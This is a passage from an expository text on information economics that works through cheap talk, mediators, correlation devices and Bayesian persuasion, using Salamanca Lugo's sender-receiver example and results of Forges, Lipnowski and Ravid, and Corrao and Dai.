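The honesty condition is much easier to satisfy than the indifference condition for cheap talk. A sender who chooses between two messages at random must get the same payoff from both. A mediator randomises for her, so she only has to prefer the lottery after a true report to the one after a false report. In the job interview, type 1 reports truthfully even though this gives her position C one time in five, because a false report would give her C four times in five.

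A mediator could also use more complicated procedures, such as questioning the sender over several rounds or sending the receiver hints instead of recommendations. The revelation principle, which Forges and Roger Myerson each proved in a general form in 1986, makes it unnecessary to study them. Any equilibrium outcome of any form of communication, with or without a mediator, is also the outcome of a communication equilibrium of the simple kind.

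To see why, suppose the mediator asks for the sender's type and then simulates the original procedure in private, using both players' equilibrium strategies. The mediator then recommends the action the receiver would have taken. A sender who lies to the mediator gets what she would have got by imitating another type in the original procedure, which could not benefit her in equilibrium. The receiver learns what he would have done but not everything he would have heard. His action was optimal after every conversation that led to it, so it is also optimal on average over those conversations.

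### Salamanca's example

Forges illustrates the value of a mediator with an example from a later version of Salamanca Lugo's paper. The sender's payoff comes first.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 2, 0 | 0, 3 | 3, 4 | 1, 5 |
| State 2 | 2, 5 | 0, 4 | 3, 3 | 1, 0 |

The receiver's payoffs are the same as in the earlier four-action example, so his best action again changes when his belief in state 1 reaches 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. The sender's payoffs don't depend on the state, and she likes action 3 best, then action 1, action 4 and action 2. The prior probability of state 1 is 2/5.

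If nobody talks, the receiver takes action 2. The sender gets 0, and he expects $\tfrac25 \cdot 3 + \tfrac35 \cdot 4 = 3.6$.

With cheap talk, the sender can get 2. Type 1 always sends a message $m$. Type 2 sends $m$ with probability 2/3 and otherwise admits to being type 2. After $m$, the receiver thinks both states are equally likely, and he takes action 3 with probability 2/3 and action 2 with probability 1/3. After the admission, he takes action 1. The sender gets 2 either way, so she is willing to randomise. The receiver expects $0.8 \cdot 3.5 + 0.2 \cdot 5 = 3.8$. (Forges's survey gives 59/15, or about 3.93, but the payoffs in the table give 57/15, which is 3.8.)

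The sender can't get more than 2 from a single message. Every message she uses must give her the same payoff, and a message can give her more than 2 only if the receiver sometimes responds with action 3. He does that only if his belief in state 1 is at least 1/2. His beliefs average 2/5, so they can't all be that high. Lipnowski and Ravid proved that a longer conversation doesn't raise the best payoff of a sender whose preferences are the same in every state.

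With persuasion, she can use a test that produces the same beliefs, and the receiver can always take action 3 when he is undecided. Her payoff is then $0.8 \cdot 3 + 0.2 \cdot 2 = 2.8$, and his is again 3.8.

A mediator who can't verify the sender's report can use the following probabilities.

| Report | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 0 | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
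| Type 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |

The sender's expected payoff is $\tfrac34 \cdot 3 + \tfrac14 \cdot 1 = 2.5$ if she reports type 1 and $\tfrac12 \cdot 2 + \tfrac12 \cdot 3 = 2.5$ if she reports type 2, so she has no reason to lie. A recommendation of action 4 reveals state 1 and a recommendation of action 1 reveals state 2, so the receiver follows both. The joint probability of state 1 and a recommendation of action 3 is $\tfrac25 \cdot \tfrac34 = 0.3$, and the joint probability of state 2 and that recommendation is $\tfrac35 \cdot \tfrac12 = 0.3$. After a recommendation of action 3, the receiver therefore assigns probability 1/2 to each state, and action 3 is one of his best choices. His expected payoff is $0.3 \cdot 5 + 0.6 \cdot 3.5 + 0.1 \cdot 5 = 4.1$.

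| Arrangement | Sender | Receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0 | 3.6 |
| Cheap talk | 2 | 3.8 |
| Mediator | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| Persuasion | 2.8 | 3.8 |

If the mediator copied the persuasive test, type 1 would get a payoff of 3 and type 2 a payoff of 8/3, so type 2 would claim to be type 1. The mediator makes this claim less attractive by sometimes revealing state 1 completely, which leads the receiver to take action 4. The sender gives up some of her payoff to be credible, but the receiver benefits because he learns more.

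The extra recommendation is typical. With persuasion, the sender never needs more different results than there are states. Salamanca Lugo shows that with a mediator, the sender may need up to the square of the number of states, which is four when there are two states.

No mediator can give the sender more than 2.5 here, as we can derive from the inequalities. Because her payoffs don't depend on the state, both reports must pay her the same amount $w$. From the payoff table,

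$$w \le 2 + \delta(3 \mid 2) - 2\,\delta(2 \mid 2), \qquad w \ge 1 + 2\,\delta(3 \mid 1) - \delta(2 \mid 1),$$

where the first inequality comes from reporting type 2 and the second from reporting type 1. The receiver follows a recommendation of action 3 only if his belief is at least 1/2, so $\delta(3 \mid 2) \le \tfrac23\,\delta(3 \mid 1)$. He follows a recommendation of action 2 only if his belief is at most 1/2, so $\delta(2 \mid 2) \ge \tfrac23\,\delta(2 \mid 1)$. Together these give

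$$w \;\le\; 2 + \tfrac23\,\delta(3 \mid 1) - \tfrac43\,\delta(2 \mid 1) \;\le\; 2 + \tfrac13(w-1) - \delta(2 \mid 1) \;\le\; 2 + \tfrac13(w-1),$$

and hence $w \le 2.5$.

For senders of this kind, Corrao and Dai express honesty as zero covariance between the receiver's belief and the sender's payoff. In the example, he ends up with beliefs of 0, 1/2 and 1 with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, and she gets 2, 3 and 1. The average of belief times payoff is $0.6 \cdot \tfrac12 \cdot 3 + 0.1 \cdot 1 \cdot 1 = 1$, which equals the product of the averages, $0.4 \cdot 2.5$. Cheap talk is stricter because her payoff must be the same at every belief that occurs. Persuasion doesn't restrict how her payoff varies with his belief.

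### Replacing the mediator with two messages

The players can reach the same outcome without reporting anything to a mediator. Before the conversation, a device draws one cell of the table below and privately gives each player an instruction. The sender then sends one of two messages, $l$ or $r$. The receiver always responds to $l$ with action 1, and his instruction covers only his response to $r$.

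| Instruction to the sender | Receiver: action 3 after $r$ | Receiver: action 4 after $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 sends $r$, type 2 sends $l$ | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Both types send $r$ | 1/2 | 0 |

If the players follow their instructions, type 1 always sends $r$, and the receiver responds with action 3 with probability 3/4 and action 4 with probability 1/4. Type 2 sends $l$ half the time, which leads to action 1. The other half of the time she sends $r$, and the receiver's instruction is then always to take action 3. These probabilities are the same as the mediator's.

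The sender's incentives depend on what her instruction tells her about the receiver's.

| Instruction to the sender | Receiver's response to $r$ | Her payoff from $l$ | Her payoff from $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 sends $r$, type 2 sends $l$ | Action 3 or 4, equally likely | 2 | 2 |
| Both types send $r$ | Action 3 | 2 | 3 |

With the first instruction, type 2 gets 2 if she sends the prescribed $l$. If she sends $r$, she may get her favourite action or a poor one, and her average payoff is also 2. Type 1 faces the same payoffs, so she is willing to send $r$. This tie is unavoidable because the two types have the same preferences but must be willing to send different messages. With the second instruction, both types strictly prefer $r$.

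The receiver has to consider four cases.

| Instruction to the receiver | Message | Belief in state 1 | Best actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 3 after $r$ | $l$ | 0 | Action 1 |
| Action 3 after $r$ | $r$ | 1/2 | Actions 2 and 3 |
| Action 4 after $r$ | $l$ | 0 | Action 1 |
| Action 4 after $r$ | $r$ | 1 | Action 4 |

Only the second row needs a calculation. If the receiver is told to take action 3 after $r$, the sender has been told "both types send $r$" with probability $\tfrac12 / \tfrac34 = \tfrac23$. Type 2 therefore sends $r$ with probability 2/3, and the receiver's belief after $r$ that the sender is type 1 is $0.4/(0.4 + 0.6 \cdot \tfrac23) = \tfrac12$. In the last row, the sender must have the other instruction, under which only type 1 sends $r$.

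The receiver learns nothing about the state from his instruction, but he does learn whether $r$ is proof of state 1 or only weak evidence for it. The sender doesn't know which it is when her instruction is for the two types to send different messages. If she did, type 2 would send $r$ whenever the receiver was going to respond with action 3, and type 1 would avoid it whenever he was going to respond with action 4.

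The sender's gain requires signals that are both private and correlated. A public signal that is unrelated to the state leaves the receiver's prior at 2/5. The players then have an ordinary conversation, in which the sender can't get more than 2, so her average over all public signals can't exceed 2 either. Private signals that are independent of each other add nothing, because the players can already randomise on their own.

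### Forges's theorem

The theorem comes from Forges (1985), in *Correlated equilibria in a class of repeated games with incomplete information*. It concerns repeated games of pure information transmission, but it applies equally to conversation. For any payoffs and any prior, the following sets of equilibrium payoffs for the two players are identical:

- the communication equilibrium payoffs of the basic decision problem,
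- the correlated equilibrium payoffs when the sender sends one message before the receiver acts,
- the correlated equilibrium payoffs of long cheap talk,
- the correlated equilibrium payoffs of the infinitely repeated game of pure information transmission.

One message is enough if there are enough possible messages to choose from. The number needed depends on the equilibrium, but an infinite set such as the whole numbers covers every case. In the repeated game, where early actions can encode a message of any length, Forges shows that a single finite device makes all the payoffs achievable.

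One half of the proof shows that correlated signals can't achieve more than a mediator, however long the players talk. This follows from the revelation principle. The mediator draws the players' signals, simulates their conversation and recommends the resulting action. If type $k$ claims to be type $k'$, she gets what she would have got in the original game by behaving as $k'$ would with the same signal. She could have done that because her signal doesn't depend on her type, and since the original strategies were an equilibrium, she wouldn't have gained from it. The same idea works in the infinitely repeated game, but the proof takes extra care because average payoffs may not converge.

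The other half takes a communication equilibrium $\delta$ and constructs a device that achieves the same outcome with one message. We can describe the device with a deck of cards. Each card has an action on its face and will have a number on its back, which serves as the message.

1. For each type $k$, the device draws an action with the probabilities $\delta(\cdot \mid k)$ and sets aside a card with that action. Different types get different cards.
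2. The device then numbers the backs of all the cards in random order.
3. The sender receives a list that gives the number of each type's card, but not the action on it.
4. The receiver receives a list that gives the action on every numbered card, but not which type it belongs to.

The sender announces the number for her true type, and the receiver looks up the action and takes it. Because the numbers are random, he learns only the action from the announcement. His belief is the same as after a mediator's recommendation, so he is willing to take the action.

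The sender's list doesn't tell her which actions are on the cards. If she announces the number for another type $k'$, she faces the probabilities $\delta(\cdot \mid k')$, exactly as if she had lied to the mediator. She could also announce a number that belongs to no type. To make this unprofitable, the deck should contain each action in proportion to its average probability across the types. An unassigned card then gives her the same lottery as reporting a type picked at random, which is never better than the truth. (If the probabilities are not fractions, the device can randomise the composition of the deck as well.)

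In Salamanca's example, an eight-card deck is enough, with action 1 on two cards, action 3 on five and action 4 on one. This general method uses eight messages, while the tailor-made device above uses two.

The method is even simpler in the job interview, where two cards are enough, one for position B and one for position C. With probability 4/5 the device gives card B to type 1 and card C to type 2, and otherwise it does the reverse. In effect, the applicant and the employer each receive a codebook for two messages, and the codebooks match with probability 4/5. A type 1 applicant sends the message that stands for B in her own codebook. The employer reads it as B with probability 4/5 and as C with probability 1/5. These are the mediator's probabilities, so both players have the same incentives as before.

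The noise that the mediator added to the applicant's report now comes from the mismatch between the codebooks. The applicant can't remove it because she doesn't know whether the employer's codebook agrees with hers.

The theorem makes $C(p)$, the sender's best correlated payoff, much easier to calculate than $N(p)$, her best Nash payoff. With a correlation device, the number of rounds makes no difference, and $C(p)$ is the optimal value of a linear programme.

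### What the device does not know

A mediator and the operator of a correlation device are both outside parties, but they know very different things. Vida and Forges (2011) make this point in *Implementation of Communication Equilibria by Correlated Cheap Talk*, in response to the objection that the device only replaces one mediator with another. A mediator learns the sender's type, whereas the operator of a correlation device receives no information from either player. A sender who wants to keep her type private from outsiders can therefore use the device but not the mediator.

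The device doesn't need the state as an input because the sender's signal is a complete plan, with an instruction for each type. The sender knows the state and follows the instruction that matches it. The device can therefore send its signals before the state is drawn. In the job interview example, the two codebooks could be printed years earlier by someone who knows nothing about the applicant.

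### When both players have private information

Vida and Forges extend the theorem to games in which both players have private information and both take actions that affect payoffs. One round of talk may not be enough in these games, as their example of a shared secret shows. Each player holds a digit, 0 or 1, and the secret is whether the two digits are equal. Each player then chooses an action, and the right choice depends on the secret. Each gets 3 if both choose correctly and 0 if both choose wrongly. If only one is right, that player gets 6 and the other gets −2.

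Each digit also comes with one of four possible codes. Each player knows the code for their own digit but not the code they would have had with the other digit. The opponent knows both, so a player who lies about their digit has to guess a code and is right one time in four. A mediator can collect the digits and codes and tell both players the right action. If a code is wrong, the mediator recommends actions at random. A liar expects $\tfrac14 \cdot 6 + \tfrac34 \cdot \tfrac74 = 2.81$, which is less than the 3 from honesty.

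Correlated signals can't give both players 3 if the conversation has a fixed last round. Both must know the secret by the end, and we can suppose that at least one sometimes needs the last message to learn it. The other player could send a random message instead, still learn the secret, and sometimes be the only one to choose correctly.

The device in their proof avoids this problem by picking the stage that matters at random and hiding it until the players have sent their messages for that stage. The players exchange encrypted messages at every stage. Codes expose most false messages, so a player who cheats is likely to be caught at a stage that reveals nothing, when the other player can still punish them. The conversation ends with probability one, but no fixed number of rounds is always enough. The theorem covers every communication equilibrium in which each type of each player gets strictly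 more than the other player could hold them to as punishment.

With one informed player and one decision-maker, no such race can occur. The informed player has nothing to learn from the decision-maker, so it doesn't matter that she reveals her information first.

### How the definition affects the gap

The theorem uses Aumann's original definition, called strategic-form correlated equilibrium because it applies to the players' full strategies. In *Implementability of Correlated and Communication Equilibrium Outcomes in Incomplete Information Games* (2014), Milchtaich uses the term "correlated equilibrium" more broadly, to include devices whose messages reflect the players' true types. He finds that devices with different capabilities produce only three classes of outcome when nobody has private information. With private information, there are 14 or 15 classes for correlated equilibrium and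 15 to 17 for communication equilibrium.

In a 1993 article on "five legitimate definitions" of correlated equilibrium, Forges compared several definitions. Forges (2006) re-examined some of them in *Correlated Equilibrium in Games with Incomplete Information Revisited* because of a mistake in the earlier article. Myerson regards communication equilibrium as the natural extension of Aumann's concept to games with private information. Forges argues that the strategic-form definition is also legitimate and makes particular sense for cheap talk.

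Even under the strategic-form definition, we have to specify the game, because correlated signals help in a sender-receiver problem only if the sender can send a message after receiving hers. If the players can't talk, the sender has no action to coordinate and the receiver learns nothing about the state. In Salamanca's example, the sender then gets 0, as she would with no communication.

In what Forges calls the "Bayesian solution", an omniscient mediator knows the state. The sender's best payoff is then the persuasion value, 2.8 in the example. The related Bayes correlated equilibrium of Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris also allows the mediator to know things that no player knows. That extra knowledge makes no difference here, because the sender already knows the state.

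A less obvious change is to let each type of sender see a signal that the other type can't. The device still doesn't need to know the state because, as Milchtaich notes, a message can depend on a player's type when different types perceive different things. This is enough to raise the sender's payoff to 2.8 in Salamanca's example.

Suppose there are three messages. The device randomly labels them $x$, $y$ and $z$, and tells only the receiver which is which. He responds to $x$ with action 3, to $y$ with action 1 and to $z$ with action 2. Type 1's signal is to send $x$, and type 2's is to send $x$ with probability 2/3 and $y$ with probability 1/3. Each type sees only her own signal.

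After $x$ the receiver's belief is 1/2, and after $y$ he knows the state is 2, so his responses are optimal. Neither type sends $z$ in equilibrium. Type 1 gets 3, her maximum payoff. If type 2's signal is to send $y$, she gets 2. She would rather send $x$, but she can't tell it apart from $z$, and guessing between them would give her 1.5 on average. If her signal is to send $x$, she already gets 3. The sender's ex ante payoff is therefore $\tfrac25 \cdot 3 + \tfrac35 \cdot \tfrac83 = 2.8$.

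The message $x$ works like a password that type 1 always has and type 2 only sometimes has. Type 2 therefore can't always imitate type 1, so the argument that correlated signals can't do better than a mediator doesn't apply.

| Arrangement in Salamanca's example | What the signals may depend on | Sender's best payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated signals, no conversation | Neither the state nor a report | 0 |
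| Correlated signals, then conversation | Neither the state nor a report | 2.5 |
| Communication equilibrium | The sender's report | 2.5 |
| Type-specific signals, then conversation | The type of sender who sees the signal | 2.8 |
| Omniscient mediator | The true state | 2.8 |

The sender gets 2 from ordinary conversation, so correlation raises her payoff by 0.5 under the strategic-form definition. Under a definition that lets signals depend on the true type, the gain would be 0.8, but the extra 0.3 comes from preventing type 2 from freely imitating type 1.

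## Senders whose preferences do not depend on the state

In Salamanca's example, the sender liked action 3 best and action 2 least in both states. Lipnowski and Ravid point out that many experts also have preferences that do not depend on the state. Salespeople want to sell whatever pays the highest commission, politicians want to win elections and lawyers want favourable rulings. Economists call such preferences "transparent motives", and they allow an exact comparison of Nash equilibrium, correlated equilibrium and persuasion.

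The comparison is simpler because an action $a$ gives every type of sender the same payoff $U(a)$. Any type can imitate any other, so in equilibrium all types must expect the same payoff, with or without a mediator or a correlation device. A device that raises the sender's ex ante payoff therefore raises every type's payoff by the same amount. (Persuasion is different, because a type can't fake the result of a test.)

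When the sender's preferences do not depend on the state, the set $\mathbf{V}(\mu)$ of payoffs available at belief $\mu$ is an interval of numbers rather than a set of lists with one entry per type. Its upper end is $u(\mu)$, the sender's payoff when the receiver breaks ties in her favour. A payoff $w$ is an equilibrium payoff of the one-message game if and only if the prior is an average of posteriors whose intervals all contain $w$.

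### What one message is worth

Suppose some posteriors average to the prior $p$, and $u$ is at least $w$ at every one of them, where $w \ge u(p)$. Lipnowski and Ravid prove that the sender can then get exactly $w$ in equilibrium, even if she strictly prefers some of these posteriors to others. We can therefore find her best payoff without checking whether she would lie to induce a posterior she prefers.

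Salamanca's example, where the prior probability of state 1 is 2/5, shows how the proof works. Suppose the sender's message moves the receiver's belief to either 0 or 3/4, with probabilities 7/15 and 8/15. He responds with action 1, which pays the sender 2, or with action 3, which can pay her 3. This isn't an equilibrium, because both types would send the message that leads to action 3. But the sender can make that message less informative, which moves the belief it induces from 3/4 back towards 2/5. When the belief reaches 1/2, the receiver is indifferent between actions 2 and 3, and by mixing them he can give her any payoff from 0 to 3, including the 2 she gets from action 1. Stopping there gives the cheap-talk equilibrium described earlier, with posteriors of 0 and 1/2.

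The same procedure works in general. As the belief moves towards the prior, the receiver may switch actions, but at the switching point he is indifferent and can produce every payoff in between, so the available payoffs can't jump over $w$. If a posterior ends up at a fraction $\lambda$ of its original distance from the prior, the sender divides that posterior's probability by $\lambda$ and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. In the example, $\lambda$ is $0.1/0.35 = 2/7$ for the posterior that moves and 1 for the other.

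The sender can thus water down a message that is too attractive, but she can't improve a message that is too unattractive. Her best payoff is the highest $w$ for which the prior is an average of beliefs where $u$ is at least $w$. As a function of the prior, this is the quasiconcave envelope of $u$. A function is quasiconcave if, between any two points, it never falls below the lower of its values at those points, and the envelope is the lowest such function that is nowhere below $u$. With two states, its value at $p$ is

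$$\min\Bigl\{\max_{q \le p} u(q),\ \max_{q \ge p} u(q)\Bigr\}.$$

Cheap talk can raise the sender's payoff in each valley of the graph of $u$ to the height of the valley's lower rim. Persuasion can raise it further, to the concave envelope of $u$. The payoffs in Salamanca's example are as follows.

| Prior probability $p$ of state 1 | No talk | Cheap talk | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/4 | 2 | 2 | $2 + 2p$ |
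| Between 1/4 and 1/2 | 0 | 2 | $2 + 2p$ |
| Between 1/2 and 3/4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Above 3/4 | 1 | 1 | $9 - 8p$ |

### Why longer talk does not help the sender

In the job interview, talk without a deadline raised the applicant's best payoff from 6 to 7. It cannot raise the best payoff of a sender whose preferences do not depend on the state. Lipnowski and Ravid (2020) prove in *Supplement to "Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives"* that every payoff she can get in a Nash equilibrium of long cheap talk is also available in an equilibrium with one message.

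The four frogs suggest why, since the loop was necessary there because the target set consisted of four isolated points. But a receiver has a best action at every belief and can mix when he is indifferent, so if the sender's payoff does not depend on the state, the available payoffs form an unbroken curve in the plane of beliefs and payoffs. A curve through the four frogs falls from height 1 to height −3 as the horizontal coordinate goes from −3 to −1, then rises to height 3 as it goes from −1 to 1. The curve crosses height −1 on each side of the starting point $(-1,-1)$. A single signal that leads to one of these crossings gives the sender the same payoff as the endless loop.

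The applicant in the job interview has two types with different preferences, so the corresponding curve lies in three dimensions, one for the belief and two for the payoffs. The curve can pass through all four frogs without meeting the line along which a signal would have to move the belief.

The full proof rules out every dimartingale, however long. Suppose a conversation in Salamanca's example gave the sender 2.2 at the prior of 2/5. For a belief $\mu$ in state 1 and an expected payoff $w$, define

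$$F(\mu, w) = \max\bigl\{\tfrac12 - \mu,\, 0\bigr\} \cdot \max\{w - 2.1,\, 0\}.$$

A signal changes only $\mu$ and a lottery changes only $w$. The function is convex in each variable with the other fixed, so neither kind of step can lower its expected value. At the start, it equals $0.1 \cdot 0.1 = 0.01$. At the end, it must be 0, because the receiver's best actions pay the sender more than 2.1 only at beliefs between 1/2 and 3/4. This is a contradiction, so no such conversation exists. The function is continuous, so the argument also covers talk that never ends. With more states, the argument uses a plane that separates the prior from the beliefs with high payoffs, instead of the cut-off at 1/2.

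A similar result holds if the sender also takes a payoff-relevant action after the conversation, provided that her preferences over pairs of actions don't depend on the state. Lipnowski and Ravid note that one round is still enough for her, but both players may have to speak in it because they may need a jointly controlled lottery.

### The receiver can still gain from more rounds

The supplement also gives an example in which longer talk helps the receiver. The state is 0 or 1, and state 1 has prior probability 1/8. The receiver estimates the state, and his loss is the squared error. Two of his four actions correspond to the same estimate but give the sender different payoffs.

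| Receiver's action | Estimate | Sender's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 1 |
| Middle A | 1/2 | 0 |
| Middle B | 1/2 | 2 |
| High | 1 | 2 |

The receiver's best action is Low if he assigns state 1 a probability below 1/4, High if the probability is above 3/4, and either middle action in between. If the sender sends only one message, at least one posterior is no higher than the prior of 1/8. The receiver then chooses Low, so every message must give the sender a payoff of 1. No message can raise his belief above 3/4, because High would give her 2. The most informative equilibrium leads to a belief of 0 with probability 5/6 and 3/4 with probability 1/6. At 3/4, the receiver tosses a coin to choose between the two middle actions. His expected loss is $\tfrac16 \cdot \tfrac14 = \tfrac1{24}$.

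Now let the players toss that coin jointly. On heads, the receiver takes Middle A. On tails, the sender can expect 2, and since both Middle B and High pay 2, she is willing to reveal more. For instance, she can move his belief from 3/4 to 1 with probability 2/3 and to 1/4 with probability 1/3. He then chooses High or Middle B, and his expected loss after tails falls from 1/4 to 1/12. His overall loss is

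$$\tfrac16\bigl(\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac14 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac1{12}\bigr) = \tfrac1{36}.$$

The sender still gets 1. When the receiver tossed the coin privately, the sender didn't know the result before he acted, so she couldn't use it.

### Repeated games with a state-independent informed player

Habu, Lipnowski and Ravid (2024), in *Knowing the informed player's payoffs and simple play in repeated games*, prove the corresponding result for undiscounted repeated games. If the informed player's preferences don't depend on the state, she can get each of her equilibrium payoffs in a joint plan, where she reveals information only in the initial stages. They use the canonical model, where, as Forges describes it, the informed player's actions can affect payoffs.

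The conditions for agreements in repeated games help to explain the result. If the informed player's payoffs don't depend on the state, her punishment level $f(q)$ is the same at every belief, and the uninformed player doesn't have to be lenient with one type to be harsh with another. At every belief, there is also an acceptable agreement that reveals nothing. The players can average the uninformed player's payoffs over the states, take a Nash equilibrium of the resulting single-stage game, and play its action pairs in the same proportions forever. The informed player's payoffs from acceptable agreements therefore form a non-empty interval at each belief. These intervals have no gaps between them as the belief changes, so the argument against longer talk carries over.

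Habu and colleagues note that their result doesn't extend to the uninformed player's payoffs, and the estimation example is a case where it fails. If the players repeat that decision forever and the sender's actions are only messages, they can hold the three-round conversation in the early stages. The receiver's long-run average loss is then 1/36, while no joint plan can bring it below 1/24.

### Zero covariance instead of zero variance

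These results determine the sender's best Nash payoff, $N(p)$. Her best correlated payoff, $C(p)$, equals the most she can get with a mediator. Corrao and Dai describe this mediated payoff directly in terms of beliefs and payoffs.

Let $\mu$ be the receiver's belief after the mediator's recommendation and $w$ the sender's payoff from his response. Before anyone acts, both are random. The first theorem in Corrao and Dai's paper gives three conditions that every mediated equilibrium satisfies. The beliefs average to the prior, $w$ always lies in $\mathbf{V}(\mu)$, and

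$$\mathrm{Cov}(w, \mu^k) = 0 \quad \text{for every state } k.$$

Conversely, if a joint distribution of beliefs and payoffs meets these conditions, some mediated equilibrium gives the sender the same expected payoff.

The covariance condition follows from Bayes's rule. If the sender's type is $k$, a recommendation that leads to belief $\mu$ is $\mu^k/p^k$ times as likely as it is on average over all types. A truthful report of $k$ therefore pays

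$$\mathbb{E}[w \mid k] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[w\,\mu^k]}{p^k} = \mathbb{E}[w] + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,\mu^k)}{p^k}.$$

If the covariance is positive for some state, reporting that state gives the sender a higher payoff than average, so some other report must give a below-average payoff. The type that is supposed to make that other report would lie. The sender is therefore honest only if every report gives the same payoff, which means that every covariance is zero.

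Cheap talk requires the variance of $w$ to be zero, because the sender chooses her own message and would never send one that paid less than another. A standard formula separates the variance into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(w) = \mathrm{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[w \mid k]\bigr) + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(w \mid k)\bigr].$$

The first part measures how much the expected payoff differs between types, and the second measures how much each type's payoff still varies by chance after it reports. Mediation requires only the first part to be zero. In Salamanca's example, at the prior of 2/5, the best outcome under each arrangement has these values.

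| Arrangement | Expected payoff | Variance between types | Variance within types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mediation or correlated signals | 2.5 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Persuasion | 2.8 | 0.027 | 0.133 |

The mediator exposes each type to more risk than the persuasive test does, but balances the risks so that neither type gains by lying. Corrao and Dai show that $2n-1$ recommendations are enough when there are $n$ states, compared with up to $n^2$ for senders in general.

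### Why correlation cannot close the whole gap

Corrao and Dai prove in their second theorem that if a mediator can give the sender her persuasion value, then cheap talk can too. When cheap talk gives her less than persuasion would, correlated signals may therefore close part of the gap, but not all of it.

The proof starts from any mediated equilibrium and makes the outcomes that are good for the sender more likely. Suppose belief $\mu_i$ and payoff $w_i$ occur together with probability $\eta_i$, and let $\bar{w}$ be the expected payoff. Change the probabilities to

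$$\eta_i' = \eta_i\,\bigl[1 + \varepsilon (w_i - \bar{w})\bigr],$$

where $\varepsilon$ is positive and small enough to keep them all positive. They still add up to 1, because the deviations from $\bar{w}$ average to zero. The new average belief in state $k$ is

$$\sum_i \eta_i'\,\mu_i^k = p^k + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{Cov}(w, \mu^k) = p^k.$$

The beliefs still average to the prior, so by the splitting lemma some test of the true state produces them with the new probabilities. The receiver's responses remain optimal because the beliefs themselves haven't changed. With this test, the sender's expected payoff is

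$$\sum_i \eta_i'\,w_i = \bar{w} + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{Var}(w).$$

If the variance is positive, the sender does better under persuasion than with the mediator. If it is zero, she gets the same payoff at every belief, so she could have produced the outcome by cheap talk.

In Salamanca's example, the mediator leads to beliefs of 0, 1/2 and 1, with payoffs of 2, 3 and 1 and probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the probabilities become 0.225, 0.75 and 0.025. The average belief is still 0.4, and the expected payoff rises from 2.5 to 2.725. If we raise $\varepsilon$ to 2/3, the belief of 1 no longer occurs, and the beliefs of 0 and 1/2 have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. This is the best persuasive test, with an expected payoff of 2.8.

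Correlated signals usually give the sender less than persuasion does. Lipnowski and Ravid show that with finitely many states and actions, at almost every prior, either cheap talk gives the sender the highest payoff she could get at any belief of the receiver, or persuasion gives her strictly more than cheap talk. Suppose her cheap-talk payoff is below that maximum. At almost every prior, a small change in the prior leaves her cheap-talk payoff the same. A test can therefore sometimes move the receiver to a belief where she gets the maximum, and otherwise to a belief near the prior where cheap talk still gives her the original payoff, which raises her average payoff. By Corrao and Dai's theorem, correlated signals also give her less than persuasion in these cases.

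### The criterion for correlated equilibrium

In an appendix, Corrao and Dai combine these results with Forges's theorem that correlated signals can replace a mediator. For long cheap talk, $N(p)$ is the quasiconcave envelope of $u$, and $C(p)$ is the highest expected payoff that satisfies the zero-covariance condition. Both values are the same in the infinitely repeated game in which only the receiver's actions affect payoffs. The best correlated equilibrium therefore gives the sender strictly more than every Nash equilibrium if and only if a mediator gives the sender strictly more than a single cheap-talk message does. Habu and colleagues' result also covers repeated games in which the informed player's actions affect payoffs, but Forges's theorem doesn't, so these results don't show whether the criterion holds in those games.

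Under the criterion, only three patterns are possible: all three values are equal, correlation does not help but persuasion does, or each arrangement is strictly better than the one before.

| Example | Cheap talk, $N(p)$ | Correlated signals, $C(p)$ | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller with two products | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Think tank | 1 | 1 | 5/3 |
| Salamanca's example | 2 | 2.5 | 2.8 |

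The seller is a simple case of an example that Lipnowski and Ravid analyse. She knows what each of two products is worth to a buyer and wants to sell either one. These two values and the value of the buyer's outside option, which only he knows, are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If she says nothing, he expects either product to be worth 1/2 and buys with probability 1/2. If she names the better product, he expects it to be worth 2/3 and buys with probability 2/3. This probability is the same whichever product she names, so she has no reason to lie. No test could give her a higher chance of a sale, because the buyer can never expect more on average than the value of the better product.

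For the think tank, we can check directly that correlation is useless. Let $\mu$ be the lawmaker's belief that reform 2 is the good one. The think tank gets more than 1 only if $\mu$ is at least 3/4, and less than 1 only if $\mu$ is at most 3/4. The product $(w-1)(\mu-\tfrac34)$ is therefore never negative. With zero covariance and a prior of 1/2, its expected value is

$$(\mathbb{E}[w]-1)\bigl(\tfrac12-\tfrac34\bigr) = -\tfrac14\,(\mathbb{E}[w]-1),$$

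so the think tank's expected payoff can't exceed 1.

The think tank and the lawmaker would both gain if the lawmaker learned the truth, since the think tank's expected payoff would rise to 1.5 and the lawmaker would always pass the good reform. *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (2025) shows that such inefficiency is typical. When the sender's payoff doesn't depend on the state, a cheap-talk outcome is efficient if and only if it leads to her favourite action with certainty. But even when the outcome is inefficient, a correlation device may not help.

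In Salamanca's example, unlike the think tank's, the sender's payoff falls again when the receiver becomes too sure of state 1, which lets the mediator discourage false reports. Corrao and Dai's condition for a mediator to help, directional improvability, generalises this pattern.

### How much the types may differ

The sender's types don't need identical payoffs for these results. Corrao and Dai allow type $k$ to get $\alpha^k U(a) + \beta^k$ from action $a$, where $\alpha^k$ is positive. One type of seller might, for example, earn twice the commission of another. Each type still prefers the same lotteries over actions, so the honesty condition doesn't change. Under zero covariance, the sender's ex ante payoff is

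$$\Bigl(\sum_k p^k\alpha^k\Bigr)\,\mathbb{E}[w] + \sum_k p^k\beta^k,$$

so the mediator that was best before is still best.

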